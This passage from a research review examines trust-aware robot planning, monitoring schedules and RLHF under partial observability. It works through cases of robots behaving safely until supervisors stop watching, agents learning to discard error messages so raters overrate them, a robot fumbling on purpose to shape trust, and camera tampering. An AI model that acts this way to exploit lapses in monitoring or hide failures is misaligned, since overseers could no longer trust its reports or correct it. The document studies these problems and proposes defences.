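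Now suppose that investors also see the decision, and believe that managers follow their hunches. If the market rises, investors think a manager who bought has a 2/3 chance of being good, while one who held must be bad, because a good manager would have seen the rise coming. If the market falls, they give both a 1/2 chance. Buying never looks worse than holding and sometimes looks much better, so a manager with a hunch to hold buys anyway. Investors can work this out, and the only stable outcome is that managers ignore their hunches and all do the same thing. Their decisions are right half the time, and investors learn nothing about who is good.

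Whether seeing the decision does this damage depends on how much better one hunch reflects on the manager than the other. If good managers could also recognize a falling market at least three-quarters of the time, they would have less reason to pretend, and investors would gain by watching. Prat shows that the employer does best to commit to not looking in exactly the cases where it would learn the most by looking once the decision has been made.

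Some suggestive evidence comes from finance. Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors talk to managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The result fits the model, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways too.

If designers reward a rescue robot's planner for matching expectations, the planner has an incentive to disregard what the robot's sensors have found, much as an expert worried about their career might disregard their own evidence. A robot with excellent sensors would then take the same route as one with poor sensors, so rescues would be slower and the commander couldn't tell the robots apart. In Prat's model, the risk of a visible failure keeps experts from conforming, so an employer who can reliably see results can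 also watch decisions without pushing experts to conform. The commander could likewise judge the robot by how soon the photograph arrives as well as by whether its route looks right.

### Using mistaken expectations to find the goal

A robot can also learn something about what its supervisor wants from her mistaken expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The robot could satisfy the request as stated by using the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. But the user also suggests that it fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves from the top and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

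A robot that tried to look as expected might at least fetch the ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot uses its model of the user's beliefs to work out how things would stand if the suggested plan had succeeded. There would be tea made from good leaves, and the robot would have used a ladder. The user's real goal must include the stated goal, tea, and can't include anything that this imagined result lacks:

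stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ result the user imagines

If the robot can bring about everything in the imagined result by its own means, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one feature at a time. A general question such as "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't help much, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine being different, such as the fact that tea should contain water.

To decide what to ask first, the robot considers which features would explain the trouble the user was prepared to go to. It gives each feature f a probability proportional to

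exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that includes f|)

with both costs worked out in the user's model. The parameter β says how closely people's plans track the cheapest option. Suppose the suggested plan has seven steps, while the user believes that tea of any kind takes four. If tea from good leaves would take seven, wanting good leaves accounts for the extra work completely and gets a weight of e^0 = 1. A feature that any four-step plan would produce gets e^−3, or about 0.05, with β set to 1. The robot combines these weights with how much each answer would tell it about whether the task is possible. It stops asking when it has a plan that covers everything the user might still want, or when it learns that the user wants something it can't deliver. In the tea example, this took 4.2 questions on average.

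Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one item from each goal to imitate a forgetful user, and randomly removed some rules from the user's copy of the robot's model to imitate a mistaken one. In 13 problems, the robot found a plan that was certain to satisfy the hidden goal without asking any questions. The method helped least in problems about stacking blocks, where the imagined result had few features and the robot asked about most of them. On one of the larger problems, it asked about 29 of 55 features.

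A follow-up, *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), considers users who specify a task through rewards. In one example, a robot can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so any reward that looks right to her will make the robot press the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that is correct in both her model and the robot's. It also shows the danger of optimizing for explicability, since a robot that pressed the switch she expected would end up in the unsafe state.

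Their algorithm treats her reward as evidence of the outcome she intended. Using her model, the robot works out every course of action that would be optimal under that reward. If all of them pass through a state, she may want the robot to reach it, and if none of them do, she may want the robot to avoid it. The robot then looks for a way to satisfy all these inferred preferences in the real environment. If it can't, it asks her about the states that prevent it from doing so.

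In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A robot using a simplified version of inverse reward design, an existing method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward, asked no questions but violated between about one and six of the user's expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed to violate none.

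This guarantee and the one in the earlier paper assume that the robot knows what the user believes. In the experiments, the robot was given those beliefs, and a program answered its questions in place of a person. A robot that is wrong about the user's beliefs could leave what she really wanted off its list of possibilities and never ask her about it.

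## A robot that earns trust and is then watched less

Most research on robots that behave as expected assumes that the supervisor is always watching, but real supervisors have other work to do. In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) ask how often a supervisor has to look if the robot will use an easier and possibly unsafe plan whenever it can do so without being detected.

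The robot can behave this way without malice. It may serve several supervisors with different safety rules and have no information about whose rules apply that day. Or a company that rents it out may want it free for the next job. A plan that satisfies every possible supervisor takes the robot more effort than one that satisfies only some of them.

### How often to look

In their example, a robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. The safe plan is to deliver the coffee, then go back down a long corridor and fetch the parcel. The shorter plan is to carry both on one tray. Some supervisors don't mind this, but others object because spilled coffee would ruin the parcel.

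A supervisor who objects can check the plan before the robot sets off, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. If she catches the robot using one tray, she stops it, and the robot incurs a penalty of 20 for leaving the job unfinished. If she misses it, she is to blame for the accident and incurs a penalty of 20.

| What she does | Robot's cost, two trips | Robot's cost, one tray | Her cost, two trips | Her cost, one tray |
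|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the plan | 17.80 | 23.54 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| Watches the robot | 17.80 | 26.54 | 8.00 | 9.50 |
| Neither | 17.80 | 13.54 | 0 | 20.00 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If she always checks, the robot makes two trips and her checks are wasted. If she stops checking, the robot switches to the tray and she has a reason to check again. The usual solution in game theory is for both sides to choose at random, but then the robot would sometimes use the tray, which Sengupta and colleagues consider unacceptable where safety is at stake. They instead look for a schedule of random checks that always makes the safe plan the better choice for the robot. They call the limit of such schedules the trust boundary.

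Let q_N be the share of the time when she does neither, and q_E the share when she watches the robot. She checks the plan the rest of the time. On average, using the tray then costs the robot

23.54 × (1 − q_E − q_N) + 26.54 × q_E + 13.54 × q_N = 23.54 + 3q_E − 10q_N.

Two trips always cost 17.80, so the robot will make them as long as

10q_N − 3q_E < 5.74.

If she never checks plans, q_E is 1 − q_N and the condition becomes 13q_N < 8.74, so she has to watch the robot 33% of the time. If she only checks plans, she has to do so 43% of the time, but her average effort is about 0.4 instead of 2.6.

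Checking plans is enough only because Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot never shows one plan and carries out another. They also calculate the boundary as if the robot were certain to face a supervisor who objects to the tray, although only one of the two possible supervisors in the example objects. If the robot considered each equally likely, the tray would look less risky, and a supervisor who only watched the robot at work would have to watch about 66% of the time.

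Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for money. The students knew the payoffs and knew that the robot might choose the risky plan if they monitored it too little. The best choice was to monitor for just under 20 minutes. In the first of five trials, 5 students came close to this, 18 monitored for longer than necessary, and 9 graded for too long and lost out when the robot's risky plan failed. In the last two trials, most choices were near the optimum. But 15 students who did well on average kept changing their strategies, and sometimes monitored so little that the robot took the risk. When asked about software that would calculate the best schedule, 24 of the 31 students who answered said they would follow it.

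A supervisor who follows such a schedule gets safe deliveries, but she can't tell whether the robot is built to protect parcels or only to avoid the penalty, because either kind would make two trips. The schedule also fails if the robot can detect when she is watching, as some language models can detect an evaluation. It could then make two trips when she is watching and use the tray the rest of the time.

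### Good behaviour as preparation

This game is played once, but at the end of their paper, Sengupta and colleagues warn that a robot working repeatedly with the same supervisor might choose safe, inefficient plans until she stopped watching, and then break her trust when the stakes were high.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies a similar strategy in a repeated game. In each round, two players can cooperate or defect. For example, a shop's sales program might cooperate by recommending what suits the customer, or defect by pushing something more expensive. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither gets anything. A player loses a quarter of a point each time it checks what the other did. Some players check every round. Trusting players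 check until the other player has cooperated three times, and after that only in a quarter of rounds. Others cooperate until they have earned trust, and then defect.

Over 50 rounds, a player who always cooperates with a trusting partner gets 50 points, not counting any points lost to checks. A player who cooperates for three rounds and then defects gets 3 points from those rounds, then 2 per round until the partner finds out. If the partner checks a quarter of rounds, finding out takes four rounds on average, so the defector ends up with about 11 points. If the partner checks only one round in fifty, the defector can expect about 64.

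Han and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Trusting players did well when each check took a moderate amount off their payoff and partners stayed together for many rounds. When relationships lasted about 20 rounds and every payoff was a thousand times larger, players who earned trust in order to exploit it were by far the most common. Occasional checks after trust was established greatly limited the damage. Han and colleagues call their set-up a worst case because the exploiters know exactly when their partners stop checking every round.

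In another respect it is too mild, because every round has the same stakes. Suppose the tenth of 50 rounds counts a hundred times as much as the others. A player who defects in that round gains an extra 100 points and can lose at most 40 in the remaining rounds. The threat of later discovery would not deter this, so the supervisor would have to watch that round.

### Trust as a planning objective

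Zahedi and Kambhampati later worked with Mudit Verma and Sarath Sreedharan on a robot that builds trust so that it can work more efficiently. *Trust-Aware Planning* divides the supervisor's trust into several levels, four in the tests. At each level i, she watches the robot with probability ω(i), which falls as her trust rises. Before each task, the robot learns her current level, for example by asking her questions. It then chooses among a plan that fully matches her expectations, its own most efficient plan, and a compromise between the two.

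A fully expected plan always raises her trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. With any other plan, the outcome depends on whether she watches:

- With probability 1 − ω, she doesn't watch. She learns only that the robot finished the job, and her trust rises.
- With probability ω × P, she watches and her trust stays the same. P is larger the closer the plan is to what she expected.
- With probability ω × (1 − P), she watches and her trust falls by one level.

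The average cost of a plan is

(1 − ω) × full cost of the plan + ω × cost if she watches.

If she watches an unexpected plan, she may stop it partway, so the second cost includes the work done so far and a penalty for not finishing. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest total cost over all future tasks, giving later tasks less weight.

Suppose the expected plan takes 12 units of work and the robot's own plan takes 6. If the supervisor sees the robot following its own plan, she stops it after 2 units, and the unfinished task adds a penalty of 20. If she watches with probability ω, the robot's own plan averages 6 × (1 − ω) + 22 × ω, or 6 + 16ω. In the experiment described below, people watched an estimated 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. At those rates, the robot's own plan would average 17.5 at the lowest level and 9.7 at the highest, so it would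 beat the expected plan only once the supervisor trusted the robot. Following the expected plan also builds that trust, which gives the robot another reason to do so early on.

In most settings the researchers tried, the best policy was to follow expected plans at the two lower trust levels and the robot's own plans at the two upper ones. They also tested a version of the Mars rover in which the supervisor, a human astronaut, still believes in the rover's old limits. The rover's own plans look impossible to her, so she is certain to lose trust if she sees one. The best policy here was to follow expected plans at every level except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had a value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always following expected plans. These values are negative costs, so the policy cut the rover's expected costs by more than half.

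At the highest level of trust, the astronaut watches 24% of tasks. When she sees the rover do something unexpected, her trust drops one level, but a single expected plan restores it. In the long run, the rover would use its own plans for about four in five tasks. A real astronaut would probably notice that the rover only behaved as expected after she had caught it doing something else, but the model can't represent this because it records only her current level of trust.

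### How people responded

The researchers recruited 79 students to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a student could watch the robot move across a map or earn extra points by labelling images. The students' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's own plans looked wrong to them. Students earned 100 points if the robot completed its task, lost 200 if it failed, and got 50 if they stopped it.

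After each round, the students rated the robot's predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it, which gave a trust score from 0 to 1. By the last round, the average was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose at random between expected plans and its own, and 0.39 for one that always used its own plans. The trust-aware robot's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant, but scores varied a lot between students, with standard deviations of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.33. Trust had also grown significantly more since the first round with the trust-aware robot than with the random one (p = 0.039), but not significantly more than with the robot that always used its own plans (p = 0.096). Trust grew fastest with a robot that always followed expected plans, although its lead over the trust-aware robot was not significant either.

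These results exclude students who watched three rounds or fewer, because they were considered not to have seen enough of the robot. The reported statistics imply that about 52 people remained. The excluded students may well include those who trusted the robot soonest, and a robot designed to reduce monitoring should be judged partly by its results with them. Excluding them also makes the groups harder to compare, because the robot's behaviour could have influenced how many rounds each student watched.

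Counting both the robot's work and the time people spent watching, the trust-aware robot had a total cost of 156, against 3,170 for the robot that always followed expected plans. Most of this gap comes from one task, carrying coffee between two rooms, which the robot had to do at the highest level of trust. Rubble raised the cost of the expected route to 500, while the robot's own route cost 19. The expected plans in the other three tasks cost between 8 and 17, so without the coffee task, ten rounds of expected plans would have cost the robot at most 170. The experiment shows that the policy can save a great deal when expectations are very costly to meet, but it gives little evidence about savings in ordinary cases.

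A later experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people lose trust when they see something unexpected. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, told people that a robot should put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. One group of 21 saw it ignore a purple block within easy reach, clear two red blocks off another, and use that one instead. Their trust went up, apparently because the robot succeeded. In another scenario, 18 people asked a robot to help a friend win a block-stacking contest and saw it help the friend's rival. Their trust fell, but not significantly. The groups were small. But if success matters this much to people, a robot might be able to follow its own plans sooner than the trust-aware model suggests, and even a robot with the wrong goal might keep some trust.

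### What the trust is based on

Zahedi and colleagues define a person's trust as appropriate when

probability of success that she expects = actual probability of success.

*Trust-Aware Planning* assumes that the robot has a correct model of the task, so its plans work and a supervisor who is sure they will succeed is right. She may be wrong about how the robot does the job, but she loses nothing by not watching, and both of them save time. The paper defends building complete trust on these grounds. The robot also tells her nothing false, and it doesn't switch plans when she starts watching, because it chooses each plan knowing only how likely she is to watch.

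However, her trust doesn't depend on whether the robot's model is correct. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from automation research, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose one robot has an accurate map of the storage area behind the lifts and another has a map that omits a flight of stairs. Both take the main corridor while trust is low, so the supervisor comes to trust them equally. She has seen them handle the corridor, but not the short cut they will take once she stops watching. A robot with a different goal could also start by taking the corridor, and it would gain even more from her absence.

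Trust could be better evidence if the robot earned it by explaining its plans. *Trust-Aware Planning* allows for this, because it also counts a plan as expected once the robot has explained it. The supervisor would then know about the short cut and could check it, but the robot in the experiment gave no explanations. The researchers leave open whether people care how a plan came to match their expectations.

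Rewarding a robot for gaining trust can even make it more honest, if it can gain trust only by being right. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a simulated robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The robot was at first rewarded only for keeping the person safe and saving time. When it assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends, it sometimes gave wrong advice so that they would do the right thing. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust and reducing that reward over time. In their model, the person enters each building and finds out whether there was a threat, so only correct advice builds trust. A robot doesn't have this incentive to be honest if its supervisor judges it by whether its route looks familiar.

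### When the robot's model is wrong

*Trust-Aware Planning* acknowledges that the robot's model may be wrong. It suggests that the robot should then account for the chance of failing while nobody is watching, and that a large penalty for such failures could keep it from building more trust than it deserves.

In the example with plans costing 12 and 6, suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot's map has an error that would cause an accident on its own route unless somebody stopped it. The designer sets the penalty for an accident at 1,000. At the highest level of trust, the robot is unwatched 77% of the time, so the risk adds 0.77 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 7.7, to the average cost of its own plan. That raises the average from 9.7 to 17.4, so the robot stays with the expected plan, which costs 12.

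But the planner can use only the robot's own estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, the penalty adds just 0.8. The robot's own plan then appears to cost 10.5, so the robot takes the dangerous route with nobody watching. The penalty works only if the robot has a good idea of how often it is wrong, so it fails when the robot is confidently mistaken and most needs a supervisor.

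In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot clearing bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person could step in at any time. They rewarded the robot's planner for clearing the table well, not for gaining trust. When the robot was reliable, it moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until last. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in to save the glass 31% less often than with a robot that moved the glass first. A robot that knows its weaknesses may instead have reason to make people trust it less.

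Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, it fumbled the bottles on purpose, so that the person would trust it less and take over when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36, better than the −1.65 of a policy that maximized trust. The person would be right not to trust the robot with the glass, but would wrongly conclude that it couldn't pick up bottles. A warning would have avoided this, but the robot couldn't speak.

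Software could also warn the supervisor directly. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that estimates a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, and displays a warning when trust is higher by more than a set threshold. The threshold can be lower where mistakes are more dangerous. But if the estimate of trustworthiness came from the robot's own faulty map, the warning would fail for the same reason as the penalty.

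A supervisor can protect herself without any such estimate by watching equally often however much she trusts the robot. In the example, if she watched a random 40% of tasks, the robot's own plan would have an average cost of 6 + 16 × 0.4, or 12.4. The expected plan would then have the lower cost at every level of trust, so the robot would gain nothing by building trust first. But a robot with an accurate map would also keep to the slower plan, unless it could explain the quicker one to her.

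## A software installer trained on what its rater can see

The supervisors in the robot studies could usually see what a robot was doing if they looked, but a person who rates a software agent often sees only a summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. In their example, an agent installs software by running commands on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log.

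The agent must first install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages. If it does, the log of a failed installation looks exactly like the log of an agent that stopped after installing the drivers.

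### True and apparent return

The true return of a run, G, is the total reward for everything that happened in it. The rater doesn't know everything that happened, so she averages the returns of the runs that could have produced the log, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. This average is the apparent return, G_obs.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw the whole run, so it treats her preference for one log over another as a preference between the runs themselves. With enough comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G. Training then maximizes the agent's average apparent return, J_obs, although developers want a high average true return, J.

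The rater can be wrong about a run in two directions, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They compare the trained agent with one that has the highest possible true return. The trained agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than that agent's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower. In everyday terms, deceptive inflation means looking better than one is, and overjustification means giving up true return to look good. Neither definition refers to the agent's intent.

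Keeping raters better informed can be a problem when it takes time from other useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave no time to discuss what to do next.

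### Hiding a failed installation

In the CUDA example, installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs r more. Suppose that r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time. The agent's three options then have these average true returns:

- Stop after the drivers: 1
- Install CUDA and log any errors: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5
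- Install CUDA and hide any errors: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3

The agent should try the installation and log any errors. But when the rater sees a log that mentions only the drivers, she has to guess whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If she gives a hidden failure the probability h, the log looks to her as if it is worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

With h at 50%, that comes to −2, which is better than the −4 for a log with an error message. An agent that hides its errors has an apparent return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, compared with 3.5 for one that logs them, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater now overestimates the agent by 1.5 points on average.

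The agent learns to log its errors only if 1 − 6h is less than −4, so h must be above 5/6, or about 83%. For other penalties, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r). When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated rater, the behaviour switched at exactly this threshold. A rater can therefore think the agent is probably hiding a failure and still teach it to hide failures, because she rates a confirmed failure even lower than a suspected one.

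Once the agent always hides its errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a failure, so h should be 100%. But the theory assumes that the rater's beliefs stay the same while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true return would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. She could then rate the agent correctly without reading any logs, but nobody who needed to train an agent from ratings would have that knowledge.

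This agent discards error messages whether or not anyone reads the log, so it passes the test of behaving the same when nobody watches. It fails the other two because the rater's belief has become less accurate and because an agent that failed looks the same as one that sensibly stopped.

### Paying to look good

Now suppose that the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Stopping is still worth 1 point, while trying and logging any errors is worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop. But if the rater sees only the drivers in the log and is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure, she values stopping at −4.4. She values trying and hiding errors at −2.86, and trying and logging them at −2.5, so logging looks best to her. The agent learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the error message proves that it isn't hiding anything. This is an example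 of overjustification, because the rater's belief is now accurate but the user is on average 3.5 points worse off than if the agent had stopped.

A less suspicious rater would not help, because below the 83% threshold the agent would go back to hiding errors. Whatever the value of h, the agent would not learn to stop, because hiding errors looks better to the rater as long as the installation has any chance of success. If the installation fails with its errors hidden, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the log looks better.

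In the second example, the agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. The agent can instead ask for a full log, but the rater dislikes reading it. Success scores 5 points, or 4 with the full log, and failure scores −1. If half of all attempts succeed, the default installation averages 2 points and the fully logged one 1.5, while stopping scores 0.

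When NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the rater has to judge whether the agent installed it quietly or never tried. If she thinks the probability of a quiet success is d, stopping looks worth 5d, and the fully logged installation looks worth its true value of 1.5. The agent therefore stops if d is above 30% and asks for the full log if it is below 30%. For other success rates p and penalties r, the threshold is (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5. In simulated training, the agents followed this rule in all but four of the settings tested.

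The agent doesn't learn to use the default installation at any value of d, even though it is the best choice. To the rater, a successful default installation looks the same as stopping, and a failed one looks worse. An optimistic rater gives the agent credit for work it never did, while a sceptical one leads it to produce logs that she doesn't want to read.

A robot that follows an expected but less efficient plan can also meet the definition of overjustification. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 10 points to the office, minus 1 for each minute the robot takes. The short cut behind the lifts takes three minutes and the corridor takes four, so their true returns are 7 and 6. If the manager sees the robot disappear behind the lifts and thinks there is an even chance that it has broken down, she estimates the short cut's return at only 3.5. Taking the corridor removes this underestimate but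 lowers the true return by 1 point. Whether this is a fault depends on what the true return includes. If the manager would spend five minutes looking for the robot, and her time counts as much as the robot's, the corridor is the better route and the definition no longer applies.

### Why the agent must do one or the other

Lang and colleagues prove that an agent with the highest possible apparent return, but not the highest possible true return, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with an agent that has the highest possible true return but not the highest possible apparent return. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same log.

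The proof is short. For any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so the gap between apparent and true return is E⁺ − E⁻. The same holds for the averages:

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the agent that is best, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since J_obs − J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, the agent that looks best must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error with a lower J is overjustification.

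The gap rises from 0 to 1.5 in the first CUDA example because the rater starts to overestimate the agent, and from −5.4 to 0 in the second because she stops underestimating it. Both changes occur when an optimistic rater teaches the agent not to install NumPy.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the result as an inequality. The gap must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. In the first CUDA example, the gap rises by 1.5 and the user's true return falls by 0.5.

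An error in the rater's judgment does not prove that training has failed. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the rater overestimates an agent that is already doing as well as possible, and another in which she underestimates an agent that could do better. Their results also depend on a simple model of the rater, in which she averages over possibilities and is more likely to prefer a log the better it looks to her. They expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad, and experiments have found that some language models learn to mislead human raters.

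### Training that allows for the rater's limited view

If developers knew what the rater believed when she saw each log, the training program could look for rewards that explain her ratings given those beliefs, instead of treating the ratings as judgments of what happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four settings, with r set to 1.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief when the log is silent | Best choice | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models her beliefs |
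|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that it installed quietly | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that it installed quietly | Install quietly | Install with full log | Install quietly |

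Ordinary training never led the agent to the best choice, while training that modelled the rater's beliefs did so in three of the four settings. More data would not have fixed the remaining failure, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The rater's scores can therefore be used to work out only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she thinks both kinds are equally likely when she sees a success. Both are really worth 10 points, but she would give the same ratings if a success with logging were worth 0 and a success without it were worth 20. An agent trained on the second set of values would hide its errors.

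Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Formally, it is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that leave the rater's expected return the same for every log. No amount of feedback can rule out such a change, and some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. The second CUDA setting also had this ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

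The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because other logs provide the missing information. By comparing a failed attempt with an empty log, the program learns the penalty for a failure. It can then add that penalty back to the score for "Python installed, NumPy failed" to find the value of Python alone. If a log that shows only Python scores 4.5 points more than Python alone is worth, and the rater is 90% sure that such a log means NumPy was installed quietly, NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points. Lang and colleagues prove that in cases like this, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

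Specifying the probability that a person assigns to every possible run is still unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what she believes about a few features that matter to her. In one of their examples, she rates pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one. If she never notices a flaw in any piece, her ratings would fit a reward for security flaws just as well as a penalty. Adding one piece with a flaw that she does notice resolves the ambiguity. Suppose she gives that piece −3 points and gives 2 points to the otherwise similar piece whose flaw she missed. The flaw must then be worth −5 to her, so the program can correct the second score to −3.

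This correction works only if the program has information about which flaw she missed. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might supply both the features and the rater's beliefs about them, but they haven't tested this.

### Giving the rater more to go on

Developers can also try to reduce what the rater misses. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether a product that a chatbot recommended suited the customer. For the installer, the simulation could be an attempt to run a program that needs the new package. This would solve the NumPy problem, because the program would run if the agent had quietly succeeded but not if it had stopped. It would not solve the CUDA problem, because CUDA is missing whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

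Li and colleagues add a second model, a monitor that sees the full record of the run. It writes a criticism if the record appears to show that the agent deceived the rater, and a separate verifier checks the criticism against the record. A valid criticism earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty. In the first CUDA example, an agent that hides errors is rated 1 point higher on average than one that logs them, and failures occur in half its runs. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points per failure makes logging the better choice.

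Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor and agent cannot settle into stable behavior in which the agent deceives. The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes moderate errors. They tested the method on small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-playing, question answering and online shopping. It reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative in the role-playing task, and it still helped when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. Because the monitor criticizes in ordinary language, nobody has to list the rater's possible beliefs. But someone has to record everything that matters. If the system discarded error messages before they reached the record, the monitor would be as poorly informed as the rater.

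### When a helpful assistant withholds information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can hide information from the person it works for even when both want the same thing. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Emmons and colleagues say that the assistant interferes with observations when it chooses an action that tells the person less than another action with otherwise identical effects.

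Sharing the user's goal often makes the assistant more open. In one example, a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and logging is off unless the assistant turns it on. The user can then run an experiment that earns 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she would lose half a point on average by running it, so she wouldn't. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, and she and the assistant each earn half a point on average. An assistant rewarded for this result will reveal errors that it might hide if it were rewarded for her opinion of the log instead.

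But a shared goal can also give an assistant a reason to hide things. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but can't tell her, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list to make sure she picks one that works. Each removal hides a true fact, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between interfering with a single observation and interfering through a whole policy, and they prove that the best joint strategy sometimes requires the first but never the second. If the assistant can explain which versions work, it doesn't need to do either, although explanations take time and people may misunderstand them.

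An assistant may also mislead a user to find out what she wants. For example, when she has a choice between two computers with ordinary processors, the assistant makes one look as if it specializes in graphics processing. Her choice reveals which kind she prefers, and the assistant can use that when it schedules later jobs for her. She could avoid being given this false belief by telling the assistant her preference.

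The third reason is that people make mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. In the model, people choose correctly more often when they think more is at stake. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4 points, so she picks it 98% of the time and earns 3.93 points on average. With the manual, she nearly always picks it when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so she earns slightly less, 3.86 points on average. Unlike the other two reasons, this one applies even when neither side has private information.

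Missing information is therefore not enough to show that an assistant has the wrong goal. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could tell users when they withhold something and let users override that choice. The user could then check the list of versions herself. An installer that hides failures to earn good ratings would lose its advantage if it admitted to hiding them.

### Asking the system what it knows

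Lang and colleagues suggest that the rater could also question the agent about the parts of a run she didn't see. But it is hard to train the agent to answer truthfully when she can't check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem using an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Another part picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. The system might therefore tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it.

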